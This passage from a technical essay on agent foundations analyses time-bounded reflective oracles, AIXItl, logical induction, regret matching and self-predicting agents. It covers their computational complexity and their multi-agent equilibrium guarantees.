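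For a given n, the limit is a single number b = f(n). In a query (M, p), any input is part of M's text. A time-bounded reflective oracle with limit b must answer correctly if the query has at most b symbols and M always outputs a bit within b steps. As usual, it may answer at random if M outputs 1 with probability exactly p. *Bounded Oracle Induction*, Diffractor's follow-up from November 2018, also requires that M query the oracle only about machines with the same limit.

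Writing a symbol takes at least one step, so a machine limited to b steps can only make queries of at most b symbols. There are 2^(b+1) − 1 binary texts of that length or shorter, which is 2,047 for b = 10 and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for b = 100.

The post infers from this finiteness that consistent answers exist. A commenter replied that the proof didn't seem rigorous but would probably work. We can complete it using the game that Fallenstein and colleagues construct for finite lists of queries. To meet the conditions of their theorem, we give every machine a clock that stops it after b steps and outputs 0 if the machine has not yet output a bit. A clocked machine makes at most b calls, none longer than b symbols, so we list all queries of at most b symbols and read each one as a question about the clocked version of its machine. Any Nash equilibrium of the resulting game gives consistent answers.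 The clock has no effect on a machine that already keeps to the limit, so the answers are also right about the original machine. This completion of the proof does not appear in the post or its comments.

For b = 10, the game has up to 2,047 × 21 = 42,987 players. A program can still compute an equilibrium to any precision, so the oracle is computable, as the post claims, but computing it is impractical.

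### A search with one query

Diffractor proves two theorems about what these oracles can do. One concerns nondeterministic machines, which can choose between several continuations as they run and accept an input if any sequence of choices leads to acceptance. NP is the class of problems that such machines solve in polynomial time. The theorem states that a nondeterministic search taking f(n) steps can be done in time of order f(n) with an oracle whose time limit is also of order f(n).

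The method is the same one that turned satisfiability into a single query. A random machine runs the search, flipping a coin for each of the m yes-or-no choices. It outputs 1 with probability 0 if no sequence of choices succeeds, and with probability at least 2^(−m) otherwise, so a query at the threshold 2^(−(m+1)) separates the two cases.

With 20 choices, there are 1,048,576 sequences and the threshold is 1/2,097,152. A thousand runs of the random machine would almost certainly miss a single successful sequence, but the oracle must detect it. The threshold must lie strictly between 0 and 2^(−m), because the oracle can answer at random when the machine's probability of success equals the threshold. That probability is 0 if no sequence succeeds and 2^(−m) if exactly one does. The post uses a threshold of 2^(−cf(n)), with the constant c large enough to put it below 2^(−m). The machine also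 has to calculate f(n) before it can write down the threshold, so the theorem assumes that this takes no more than about f(n) steps.

We can also use the oracle to count the successful sequences. In the example, the count has 1,048,577 possible values, so a binary search finds it with at most 21 queries. Placing each threshold halfway between two consecutive possible probabilities again rules out random answers. This small extension is not in the post.

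### A long computation in little memory

The other theorem concerns computations that use at most f(n) cells of memory but may take far more than f(n) steps. For example, a program with 100 bits of memory can count through all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) possible contents of that memory before it finishes. A machine with the oracle can get the same result in time of order f(n).

Diffractor compares the method to a long chain of people, each of whom does a little work on a sheet of paper and passes it on. One comment calls the proof unclear, and it becomes simpler if each machine advances the computation by a single step. Let a snapshot u record the contents of memory, the program's position in it and the program's internal state. Let J(u) be a machine that does the following:

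1. If u shows a finished computation, J(u) outputs the result.
2. Otherwise, it works out the next snapshot u′, asks the oracle whether J(u′) outputs 1 with probability above ½, and outputs the answer.

On the final snapshot, J outputs the correct result without querying the oracle, so the oracle's answer about that run must be correct. On the snapshot before that, J repeats the oracle's answer and is therefore also correct. The same argument applies to each earlier snapshot, so J is correct on the first. Each machine only reads a snapshot, changes it slightly and copies it into a query, which takes time of order f(n). Only the first machine ever runs, even though the chain may have 10³⁰ links.

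If the computation looped, the machines would query the oracle about one another in a circle. The oracle could then consistently answer 0 about all of them or 1 about all of them, as with the machine R, which outputs the oracle's answer about itself. This doesn't affect the theorem, because a program that solves a yes-or-no problem always halts.

The chain resembles the one that Em(A) uses to escape its limit, but each snapshot must fit into a query of bounded length. A computation that needs more memory than this exceeds the limit, so the oracle no longer has to be right about it.

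If f is a polynomial, the theorem covers all of PSPACE, the class of problems that programs can solve with polynomial memory. A polynomially bounded reflective oracle would therefore let a polynomial-time machine decide every problem in PSPACE, such as who wins from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. PSPACE also contains every problem in NP, because a program can try all sequences of choices one after another and reuse the same memory.

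### How powerful these oracles are

A commenter asks for an upper bound on the power of these oracles, which the post doesn't give. The two arguments below give an upper bound and improve the lower bound. Neither comes from the literature.

For the lower bound, we write an ordinary computation as a table with one row for each time step and one column for each memory cell. We mark the program's position and internal state in the cell where it is working. The content of a cell then depends only on three cells in the previous row: the same cell and its two neighbours. For each entry, we define a machine that computes it by asking the oracle about those three entries, one bit at a time if an entry takes several bits. The machines for the first row read their entries from the input, so the oracle is right about them. It must then be right about the second row, the third row and so on.

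A row number with 100 binary digits takes about 100 steps to write, but it can refer to a step near 2¹⁰⁰ of the computation. With the table, unlike the chain of snapshots, no machine has to copy the whole memory, so the memory can be exponentially large too. A polynomially bounded oracle therefore decides every problem in EXPTIME, the class of problems that programs can solve in at most 2 to the power of some polynomial in the input length steps. EXPTIME contains PSPACE and is known to contain problems with no polynomial-time algorithm, which nobody has proved about PSPACE.

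The upper bound comes from treating the oracle's answer probabilities as unknowns. With limit b there are fewer than 2^(b+1) of them, and each machine's output probability is a polynomial in these unknowns. The answers are consistent if they satisfy a system of polynomial equations and inequalities whose size is exponential in b. John Canny showed in 1988 that memory polynomial in the system's size is enough to decide whether such a system has a solution. So any problem that a polynomial-time machine solves with every valid polynomially bounded oracle is in EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. The power of these oracles therefore lies somewhere between EXPTIME and EXPSPACE.

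### Computing the oracle takes longer than its limit

The proof that no algorithm computes an ordinary reflective oracle uses a machine C that runs the supposed algorithm on a query about C and outputs the opposite of its answer. When the oracle answers only about machines with a time limit, the same argument no longer rules out such an algorithm, but it does set a minimum on the algorithm's running time.

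Suppose an algorithm estimates the answers of an oracle with limit b to within ⅓, and we build C from it. If C finishes within b steps, the oracle must be right about it, which leads to the same contradiction as before. So C must take more than b steps, and there is then no contradiction because the oracle may answer anything about a machine that exceeds the limit. The algorithm must therefore take more than b − k steps on this query, where k is the small number of steps C needs for everything else.

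The table of cells raises this minimum. Let C′ run the algorithm on a query about the final cell of its own computation table, then write the opposite of the answer in that cell. Even if C′ takes 2^(b/c) steps, for a suitable constant c, every machine that computes one cell of the table still finishes within the limit b. The oracle must therefore answer correctly about the final cell, but the algorithm answers incorrectly. So every algorithm without coin flips needs more than 2^(b/c) steps on some query, once b is large enough. This argument, like the simpler one about C, is derived here and modelled on Leike and colleagues' diagonal machine.

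Coin flips don't help an algorithm that must sample answers with exactly the oracle's probabilities. When the oracle has to answer 1, the sampler must return 1 whatever its coins show, so C′ can run it with every coin set to heads and obtain the same contradiction. But if the sampler may return a wrong answer on 1% of its runs, the argument fails, because fixing the coins might produce a wrong answer. If such a sampler ran in polynomial time, coin-flipping programs could solve every EXPTIME problem in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Complexity theorists consider this extremely unlikely, but nobody has disproved it.

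An agent that has b steps and an oracle whose own computation doesn't count toward that limit is thus much more powerful than an agent that has only b steps. If two agents computed the oracle's answers themselves, without coin flips, they would exceed the limit, and the oracle would no longer have to be right about either of them.

### AIXItl

The best-known version of AIXI with a time limit is Marcus Hutter's AIXItl, which has no oracle. Its two parameters are a time t per step of interaction and a program length l. Ideally, an agent that takes time t would do at least as well as every other agent that takes time t. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter doubts that such an agent exists. Similarly, no computable predictor does at least as well as every other computable predictor. AIXItl instead competes with all programs of length at most l that take time at most t, and takes about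 2ˡ times as long as they do.

Hutter first considers a simpler design that replaces AIXI's environments with a weighted mixture of environments of length at most l and running time at most t. If the agent looks h steps ahead, it must consider every sequence of h actions and percepts, so its computing time also grows exponentially with h. Even so, it is only guaranteed to match agents that search through all these futures by brute force. In chess, a brute-force player with a reasonable amount of time is very weak, so even a player that beats it may be of little use.

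AIXItl therefore compares complete policies, which may use any method and may keep notes from one step to the next. At each step, a policy returns both an action and an estimate of the reward it expects to earn. Without a check on these estimates, a policy that always promised the highest possible reward would win every comparison. As *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* describes, AIXItl admits only policies whose estimates are provably valid, meaning that they never exceed the expected reward under AIXI's own mixture of environments:

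1. Before the first step, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps the policies of length at most l that have such a proof.
2. At each step, it runs every remaining policy for time t.
3. It takes the action of the policy with the highest estimate.

AIXI's expected reward is uncomputable, but a program can approximate it from below, so a policy can justify a higher estimate by calculating for longer.

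AIXItl's computing time per step is of order t·2ˡ. If l is 100 bits, about enough to store a 12-letter word, and t is a million operations, AIXItl needs about 1.3 × 10³⁶ operations for each action. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ operations per second would take 40 billion years to choose one action.

Two AIXItl agents face the same problem as two AIXI agents. Each agent considers only policies that run in time t, so none of these policies can simulate the other agent, which takes about 2ˡ times as long. A policy might prove something useful about the other agent without running it, but AIXItl does not guarantee that any policy will.

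### What a reflective AIXItl would need

*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* calls it "pretty likely" that a variant of AIXItl can be built with a time-bounded oracle, but leaves the construction to future work. Most of the parts needed for the construction exist, although the following account of how they might fit together is not from the literature.

The analysis of a single decision is almost the same as with an unbounded oracle. If the machine E that compares the two actions finishes within the time limit, the oracle must be right about it, so the agent chooses the better action. Other agents in the world add to E's running time only the time they need to write their own queries. If all the players' machines finish within the limit, the players play a Nash equilibrium, as they do with an unbounded oracle.

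Learning requires a mixture of hypotheses, but the agent does not have to run all 2ˡ programs. A machine can draw one program of length at most l at random and run it, and the oracle can report the resulting probabilities. Because the oracle evaluates the mixture, the agent's running time does not include the factor 2ˡ.

The harder step is to condition the mixture on the agent's history. In the 2015 talk that introduced reflective AIXI, Fallenstein and colleagues use rejection sampling to do this for prediction. Their predictor draws a hypothesis, accepts it with the probability it gave to the history, and otherwise starts again. The expected number of attempts is one divided by the mixture's probability for the history. After 40 fair coin flips, that is typically a trillion or more. The procedure halts with probability 1, but its running time has no fixed upper bound.

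*Bounded Oracle Induction* avoids these repeated attempts in a predictor modelled on a betting market. The predictor uses binary search to estimate the probability of the history and the probability of the history followed by a 1, then divides the second by the first. The number of search steps grows roughly in proportion to the length of the history, so a 40-bit history no longer requires a trillion attempts. The predictor also gives a small share of its weight to the uniform distribution, so no history becomes too improbable for the search to measure.

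The predictor's traders, the programs that bet against it, can query the oracle about the predictor without running it, but the oracle's time limit must be higher than their own. According to the post, if the traders have f steps on day d and the predictor considers l bits, the oracle's limit must be of order l³ + d³l² + lf + f log f. For example, if f = d² and l = 2d, the limit grows like d⁵. Diffractor suggests, as a future direction, that the approach might lead to a variant of AIXI.

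Such an agent would also have to plan. A machine could sample one possible future by drawing each percept from the mixture and querying the oracle for the agent's next action, so its running time would grow linearly rather than exponentially with the number of steps ahead. But no one has yet proved that the whole construction works. With an unbounded oracle, the best response to a class of strategies belongs to the class because no limit applies to the extra computation it needs. With a time limit, each layer of computation adds running time that has to be accounted for. The agent has to be fast enough to be among its own hypotheses, and the mixture of those hypotheses has to fit within the oracle's limit. The agent's running time also grows with its history, so all these limits must rise together. Someone would then have to prove, as was done for AIXItl, that the agent does at least as well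 as every policy in some definite class.

Even a complete construction would have bounded computing time only if the time needed to compute the oracle were not counted. Otherwise it could take far longer than AIXItl. AIXItl's computing time is exponential in l, which stays fixed, whereas the time needed to compute the oracle is, in the worst case, exponential in the length of the queries. These get longer with every step because an agent normally includes its history in them.

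None of the main papers on reflective oracles constructs such an agent. According to the 2015 talk, the real world contains no reflective oracles, and real systems will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict one another. Leike and colleagues and Wyeth and colleagues prove limit computability, which gives no time bound. Wyeth considers reflective AIXI an underappreciated approach because a limit-computable oracle gives it an anytime algorithm, but the algorithm does not indicate when its preliminary action is good. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) improves on AIXItl in a different way and still models the environment as an ordinary Turing machine. The reflective predictor that Kusum studied in 2026 can use its own forecasts to build new hypotheses, but the results concern what is computable with the oracle, not how many steps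 the computation takes.

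## Which agents with bounded computing time come closest

Nobody has built a reflective AIXI that runs in a realistic time, but other designs pursue much the same goal without a reflective oracle. A feasible counterpart of reflective AIXI would need all of the following (the list is not from the literature):

- a stated and realistic bound on its computing time;
- a class of hypotheses that includes agents like itself;
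- a proved guarantee that it learns to predict the other agents or comes to play nearly optimally;
- no device that all the agents must share.

Reflective AIXI has the hypotheses and the guarantee, but no time bound, and it needs a shared oracle. AIXItl has a time bound, though not a realistic one, and none of the policies it considers can simulate another AIXItl. The standard is high. Wyeth expects a complete theory of bounded rationality to be something like an optimal program for a given physical machine, and he thinks even an approximate theory would solve AI in practice.

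### Two drivers with different oracles

Agents would need to share an oracle even if oracle calls cost nothing. Take the two drivers from before, who collide unless they choose the same side of the road. Some reflective oracles lead both drivers to choose the right, and others lead both to choose the left. Suppose the first driver has an oracle that favours the right and the second has one that favours the left. (This example follows from the definition and is not in the literature.)

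The first driver queries its oracle about a machine that contains the second driver's program. The answer is correct for a second driver who uses the same oracle. That driver would choose the right, so the first driver does too. By the same reasoning with the other oracle, the second driver chooses the left. The drivers collide every time, even though both oracles satisfy the definition on every query and each driver plays its part in a Nash equilibrium.

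Learning can help if the drivers meet every day. Always driving on the left is a computable strategy, so the first driver's hypotheses include it, whichever oracle that driver has. But if the second driver is also a learner, its strategy depends on its own oracle. Only countably many strategies are computable from a given oracle, while every strategy is computable from some reflective oracle. So whichever oracle the first driver has, the second could have one that lets it play strategies outside the first driver's hypotheses, and the convergence theorems do not cover that case.

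Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify. They note that people should model others as having roughly the same computing power as themselves. Since that power is limited, any chain of "I think that you think" must end somewhere. A reflective oracle is one possible model of how the chain ends, but it requires everyone's chain to end in the same way.

They do defend the assumption in some cases. An agent that predicts its own behaviour can sensibly use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and the world. Its predictions should still converge if nothing else in the world uses an oracle and the world's behaviour is among its hypotheses. This is a good defence for a single agent, but it doesn't apply to two drivers whose behaviour depends on different oracles.

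The suggestion by Wyeth and colleagues that members of a common culture might share an oracle is less convincing. A culture can settle which side of the road to use, but a reflective oracle settles every question of this kind at once, including questions about programs that nobody has written yet. Their other example, the parts of a single mind, is more convincing because a single process could compute one table of answers for all the parts.

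The choice of shared oracle also matters, since some oracles make the drivers choose at random and collide half the time. Wyeth thinks agents playing against copies of themselves would probably want a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle, but he has not yet studied the idea.

### Logical induction

An agent without an oracle may have another program's source code and still be uncertain what the program will do, because the agent has no time to run it. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a computable algorithm that handles such uncertainty by assigning probabilities to all statements of a formal language, including statements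 about the outputs of programs, and improving them over time.

The algorithm treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of ½. Each day, a theorem prover adds statements to a list of those it has proved, and traders buy and sell shares. The traders are programs that run in time polynomial in the day number. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss is possible if it would result from some assignment of true and false that the proved statements have not yet ruled out. A logical inductor is any sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

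This condition means that every price must converge. If the price of a statement kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could gain at least 20 cents each time without risk. The prices of a statement and its negation must also add up to one dollar in the limit, because if the two together cost 90 cents, a trader could buy both and gain 10 cents without knowing what the statement means. And if a tenth of the digits of π are 7s and no fast method predicts which ones, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

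On day n, the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues does the following:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all polynomial-time traders.
2. For each trader k and each whole number b, it creates a cautious version of the trader by scaling down the trades so that they can never lose more than b dollars in total.
3. It adds up the trades of all these versions, giving each a weight of 2^(−k−b). (For large b the scaling changes nothing, so the sum can be computed.)
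4. It searches through possible prices until it finds some at which the combined trade gains at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true.

The combined trade therefore never gains more than $1 in total. All the other versions together lose at most $2, so if one trader could exploit the market, the combined trade would exploit it too, which means that no trader can exploit it.

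Step 4 relies on a fixed point, as does the existence of reflective oracles. Here, a rule raises the price of every statement the combined trade would buy and lowers the price of every statement it would sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. At a fixed point, the combined trade buys only statements priced at $1 and sells only statements priced at $0, so it can't gain anything. A fixed point exists because the algorithm requires the traders' orders to change continuously with the prices. A brute-force search then finds prices that are rational numbers and close enough to the fixed point.

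Continuity also protects the market from paradoxes. Let χ be a statement that is true exactly if its own price on day n is below 50 cents. If traders could buy χ at any price below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, no price would be stable. Suppose instead that a trader buys one share at 49 cents, sells one at 51 cents, and changes its order gradually in between. At 50 cents it doesn't trade, so the price can stay there. This gradual change in demand has an effect similar to that of a reflective oracle's random answers about the liar machine. Garrabrant and colleagues mention a variant even closer to a reflective oracle, in which traders don't see the prices but can sample a statement's truth value, which comes out "true" with probability equal to its price.

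Statements can be about any program, so a logical inductor can have beliefs about itself and other logical inductors without running them. Inductors also don't need to share an oracle. Two inductors may disagree for a long time about the output of a program that halts, but the theorem prover eventually proves what the program outputs, and both inductors' prices converge to the truth. Two reflective oracles, by contrast, can disagree forever about the machine R, because R's output depends on which oracle it uses.

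Logical inductors fall short mainly on the time bound. Their running time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices. Garrabrant and colleagues do not specify the running time, but they call it "abysmal". They also prove that there is no computable bound on how long a logical inductor takes to recognise a theorem.

Suppose a computable function f gave, for every provable statement and every ε, a day after which the statement's price stays above 1 − ε. Then an algorithm could decide whether any statement is provable by searching in parallel for a proof and for a day on which the price is too low for a provable statement according to f. If the statement is provable, the algorithm finds the proof. If it isn't, the price converges to less than $1, because a logical inductor never becomes certain of an unprovable statement, and the algorithm eventually finds a day on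 which the price is too low. But no algorithm can decide provability for a theory that includes arithmetic, so no such f exists for any logical inductor, however efficient.

A similar argument, which is not in the paper, shows that no logical inductor computes its prices in polynomial time. If one did, a polynomial-time trader could compute the price of χ in advance. The trader would buy one share if the price was below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. The market allows this order because a fixed number of shares is a continuous function of the price. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and the share pays $1. Otherwise χ is false and the share pays nothing. Either way, the trader gains at least 50 cents, and by waiting for each bet to settle before making the next, it never risks more than $1. It would therefore exploit the market.

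A logical inductor must be slower than the traders it withstands. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the method also works with linear-time traders. This would allow a faster inductor, but it would still have to be slower than its traders, even leaving aside some overhead.

The same gap weakens the guarantee against an equally powerful opponent. A logical inductor is guaranteed to learn a pattern only if a polynomial-time trader can exploit it, and another inductor's choices may take much longer to compute. In Matching Pennies, if the opponent plays heads half the time in a way that no such trader can predict, the price of "the opponent plays heads" approaches 50 cents. No fast program can make a better prediction, but a slower one might predict the opponent's moves exactly.

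A logical inductor also doesn't make decisions. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that it can't direct its effort to the questions that matter for a choice, and they can't guarantee that it gives sensible answers about what would follow from a false statement. Before Fermat's last theorem was proved, a mathematician could usefully describe what would follow if it were false, but given the proof, every statement follows from that assumption, including 1 = 2. An agent that has proved which action it will take faces the same difficulty when it considers the alternatives.

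The requirement of near-optimal play is therefore unmet, but whether it can be met is an open problem. Wyeth notes that the best current proposals for making decisions using probabilities for the results of computations beat all polynomial-time methods but take exponential time. He sees more promise in infra-Bayesianism, a research programme to find algorithms with provably good properties without assigning such probabilities.

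### Players that learn from regret

Some fast learning methods do not model how other players think. One of the best known is regret matching, which the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000. A simple version for two actions requires only that the player knows its own payoffs and sees the others' moves. After each round, the player calculates its regret for each action, which is how much more it would have earned so far by always choosing that action against the moves the others actually made. In the next round, it chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret for that action, counting negative regrets as 0. If neither regret is positive, it may choose either action.

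The proof that this works is short. Let r₀ and r₁ be the two regrets, with negative values counted as 0, and suppose that action 1 would earn d more than action 0 in the next round. The player doesn't know d in advance. It plays 0 with probability r₀/(r₀ + r₁), and its regret for action 1 then changes by d. It plays 1 with probability r₁/(r₀ + r₁), and its regret for action 0 then changes by −d. So the expected change in r₀² + r₁² is at most

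2r₁d · r₀/(r₀ + r₁) − 2r₀d · r₁/(r₀ + r₁) + d² = d².

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, d² is at most 1, so after T rounds the expected value of r₀² + r₁² is at most T. The average regret per round is therefore typically at most 1/√T, which is 0.01 after 10,000 rounds. This holds whatever the opponents do, as long as they can't see the player's coin flip for the current round.

Two drivers who use this method can learn to avoid each other without sharing anything. Suppose they collide on the first day, with the first driver on the right and the second on the left. Each regrets not having chosen the other side, so both switch and collide again. On the third day, each driver's two regrets are equal, so both flip a fair coin. If they choose the same side, both stay on it from then on. If not, they keep choosing at random, with new odds.

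This kind of learning leads to correlated equilibria, of which Nash equilibria are a special case. In a correlated equilibrium, an outside signal may coordinate the players' moves, and no player can gain by departing from its assigned move. For example, a traffic light might send both drivers to the left or both to the right, each half the time. With two actions, regret for action 1 comes only from rounds in which the player chose action 0, so low regret means that switching in those rounds would have gained almost nothing on average. When every player has low regret for both actions, the recorded frequencies of their joint moves nearly satisfy the conditions for a correlated equilibrium. With more than two actions, each player must track a separate regret for every pair of actions.

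Matching Pennies has only one correlated equilibrium, which is also its Nash equilibrium. Let HT be the fraction of rounds in which the first player chooses heads and the second tails, and define HH, TH and TT similarly. The first player wins when the sides match, so it has no regret only if HH ≥ HT and TT ≥ TH. The second player wins when they differ, so it has no regret only if TH ≥ HH and HT ≥ TT. Together these conditions give HH ≥ HT ≥ TT ≥ TH ≥ HH, so all four fractions equal ¼. A few additions per round therefore produce the same frequencies as a reflective oracle.

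In the 1990s, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra also obtained correlated equilibria, with players who forecast one another's moves. A forecaster is calibrated if heads comes up about 30% of the time in the rounds where it forecast a 30% chance of heads, and likewise for every other forecast. If a player always takes the best reply to a calibrated forecast, its action is also the best reply to the others' average play in the rounds with that forecast, so the player would not have gained by switching to another action in those rounds.

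No deterministic method is calibrated against every opponent. An opponent that runs the method and plays heads exactly when the forecast is below 50% makes every forecast wrong, just as machine C does with any algorithm for a reflective oracle. But a forecaster that randomizes can be calibrated against all of them. Suppose it divides its forecasts into ranges of ten percentage points. If heads came up more than half the time in rounds with the forecast "40 to 50%", and less than half the time in rounds with "50 to 60%", the forecaster chooses between these two forecasts at random. It sets the odds so that, whatever the opponent plays, the expected changes in the two errors offset each other, as with regrets.

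If no forecast has a good record, the lowest must have been too low, because heads can't come up less than 0% of the time, and the highest must similarly have been too high. Somewhere between them, a forecast that was too low must be next to one that was too high. The path and the diagonal must cross for a similar reason in the one-query case of a reflective oracle. Like the oracle, the forecaster also depends on independent randomness, because an opponent that could see the forecaster's current coin flip would defeat it.

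Regret matching and calibrated forecasting run in realistic time in games with few actions, have proved guarantees and need no shared device. But they do not meet the requirement for hypotheses about agents like themselves, because they have no hypotheses about how other agents reason. This omission is a design choice rather than a proved limit, but it can provably lower their payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, a player whose average regret vanishes must defect in almost every round. Against tit-for-tat it earns about 1 per round, although always cooperating would have earned 3. Regret doesn't include this loss because it is calculated with the opponent's past moves held fixed.

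Another limit applies to every fast learner. Suppose two programs took polynomial time per round and always came close to a Nash equilibrium of a given one-round game within a polynomial number of rounds. Running both programs on the same computer would then find approximate equilibria in polynomial time. But finding them is PPAD-complete even for two players when the permitted error shrinks fast enough as the number of actions grows, so such programs probably don't exist. Correlated equilibria avoid this obstacle because their conditions are linear in the frequencies of joint moves, whereas a Nash equilibrium also requires the players' moves to be independent, which means multiplying their probabilities.

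### Models that predict their own actions

Another approach is to train a model, such as a neural network, to predict both what an agent will observe and what it will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops a theory of such agents and notes that AI agents based on large pretrained models already have such models.

According to the paper, existing learning methods are poorly suited to worlds with other learners. Standard reinforcement learning improves a policy using past experience as if the world stayed the same, even though the other agents are changing. Some newer methods estimate how an agent's actions affect what others learn, but they often assume the others make no such estimates. The most impressive practical results so far come from purely competitive games and purely cooperative tasks. Reliable learning in games with mixed motives, such as negotiations, remains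 unsolved.

The paper's theorems concern an idealised agent with an oracle in place of a trained model. Besides ordinary reflective oracles, the paper considers a new kind called a reflective universal inductor (RUI) oracle. It answers whether a single predictor gives the next bit b a probability above p after the history h. The predictor is a weighted mixture of all programs that may query this oracle, within limits on the number of queries. Consulting the oracle therefore resembles consulting a trained model. An RUI oracle leaves out the probability that a program never halts, whereas a reflective oracle assigns that probability to actual outputs.

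The new oracle limits a program's queries but not its computing time. Before writing each bit, the program must compute a number N without using the oracle, and it may then make at most N queries. The oracle can't be computable either, because its predictor learns every computable sequence, which no computable predictor can do.

Agents with different priors can share a reflective oracle, but agents that share an RUI oracle must also share a prior, because the prior is built into the oracle. The paper leaves open whether a given prior allows more than one RUI oracle. If it does, even agents with the same prior could have different oracles, like the two drivers.

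The limit on queries prevents these agents from planning over an infinite future, so they plan a finite number of steps ahead. In principle, a fixed number could be enough. If an agent plans one step ahead and its model learns to predict the resulting actions, then planning one step ahead with the improved model amounts to planning two steps ahead, and so on. This is the idea behind Self-AIXI.

The convergence proof for agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead needs a condition like the "reasonable off-policy" assumption for Self-AIXI. Consider the gap between the reward an agent could get by acting optimally and the reward it would get by acting as its model predicts. On average, this gap must not be much larger after an action the agent rarely takes than after its usual actions. In 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* showed that mixtures with Solomonoff's prior do not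 satisfy the condition, so the proof does not cover agents that use them.

Agents that look further and further ahead, with ever greater accuracy, don't need this condition. The paper proves that they converge to approximate subjective equilibria, but the work per action then grows without limit. With four actions and four possible observations, a full search covers about a million futures at five steps and about a trillion at ten. (These figures follow from the definition of a full search, not from the paper.)

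The equilibria may also be of little value, because each agent's beliefs only have to fit what it experiences. The paper proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make them a subjective Nash equilibrium. For example, two drivers could collide every day, each convinced that if it switched sides, the other would switch too. Neither switches, so neither learns that this belief is false. The paper suggests adding active exploration, such as Thompson sampling, but leaves for future work how to adapt it to agents that predict themselves.

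If a trained network replaced the oracle, each prediction would take a fixed amount of computing time, and a fixed planning depth would then give the agent a realistic time bound. A shared predictor is also more plausible for agents that run copies of the same network than for agents in general. However, the network may no longer include the agent among its hypotheses, because the agent consists of the network and a planner that consults it many times. To predict the agent's next action, the network would have to find in one step what the planner finds by examining perhaps a million futures.

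A deterministic network is certain to fail at predicting some opponents, because an opponent with a copy of the network trained on the same data can always choose the move to which the network assigns a lower probability. Random forecasts would restore calibration, but they would not make the individual moves predictable.

A network might predict other opponents, including ordinary copies of itself, well enough for practical purposes. The theorems in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* don't establish this, because they require the agent's hypotheses to include the exact behaviour of the agent and its world. It remains unresolved how large an error the agents could tolerate and still converge.
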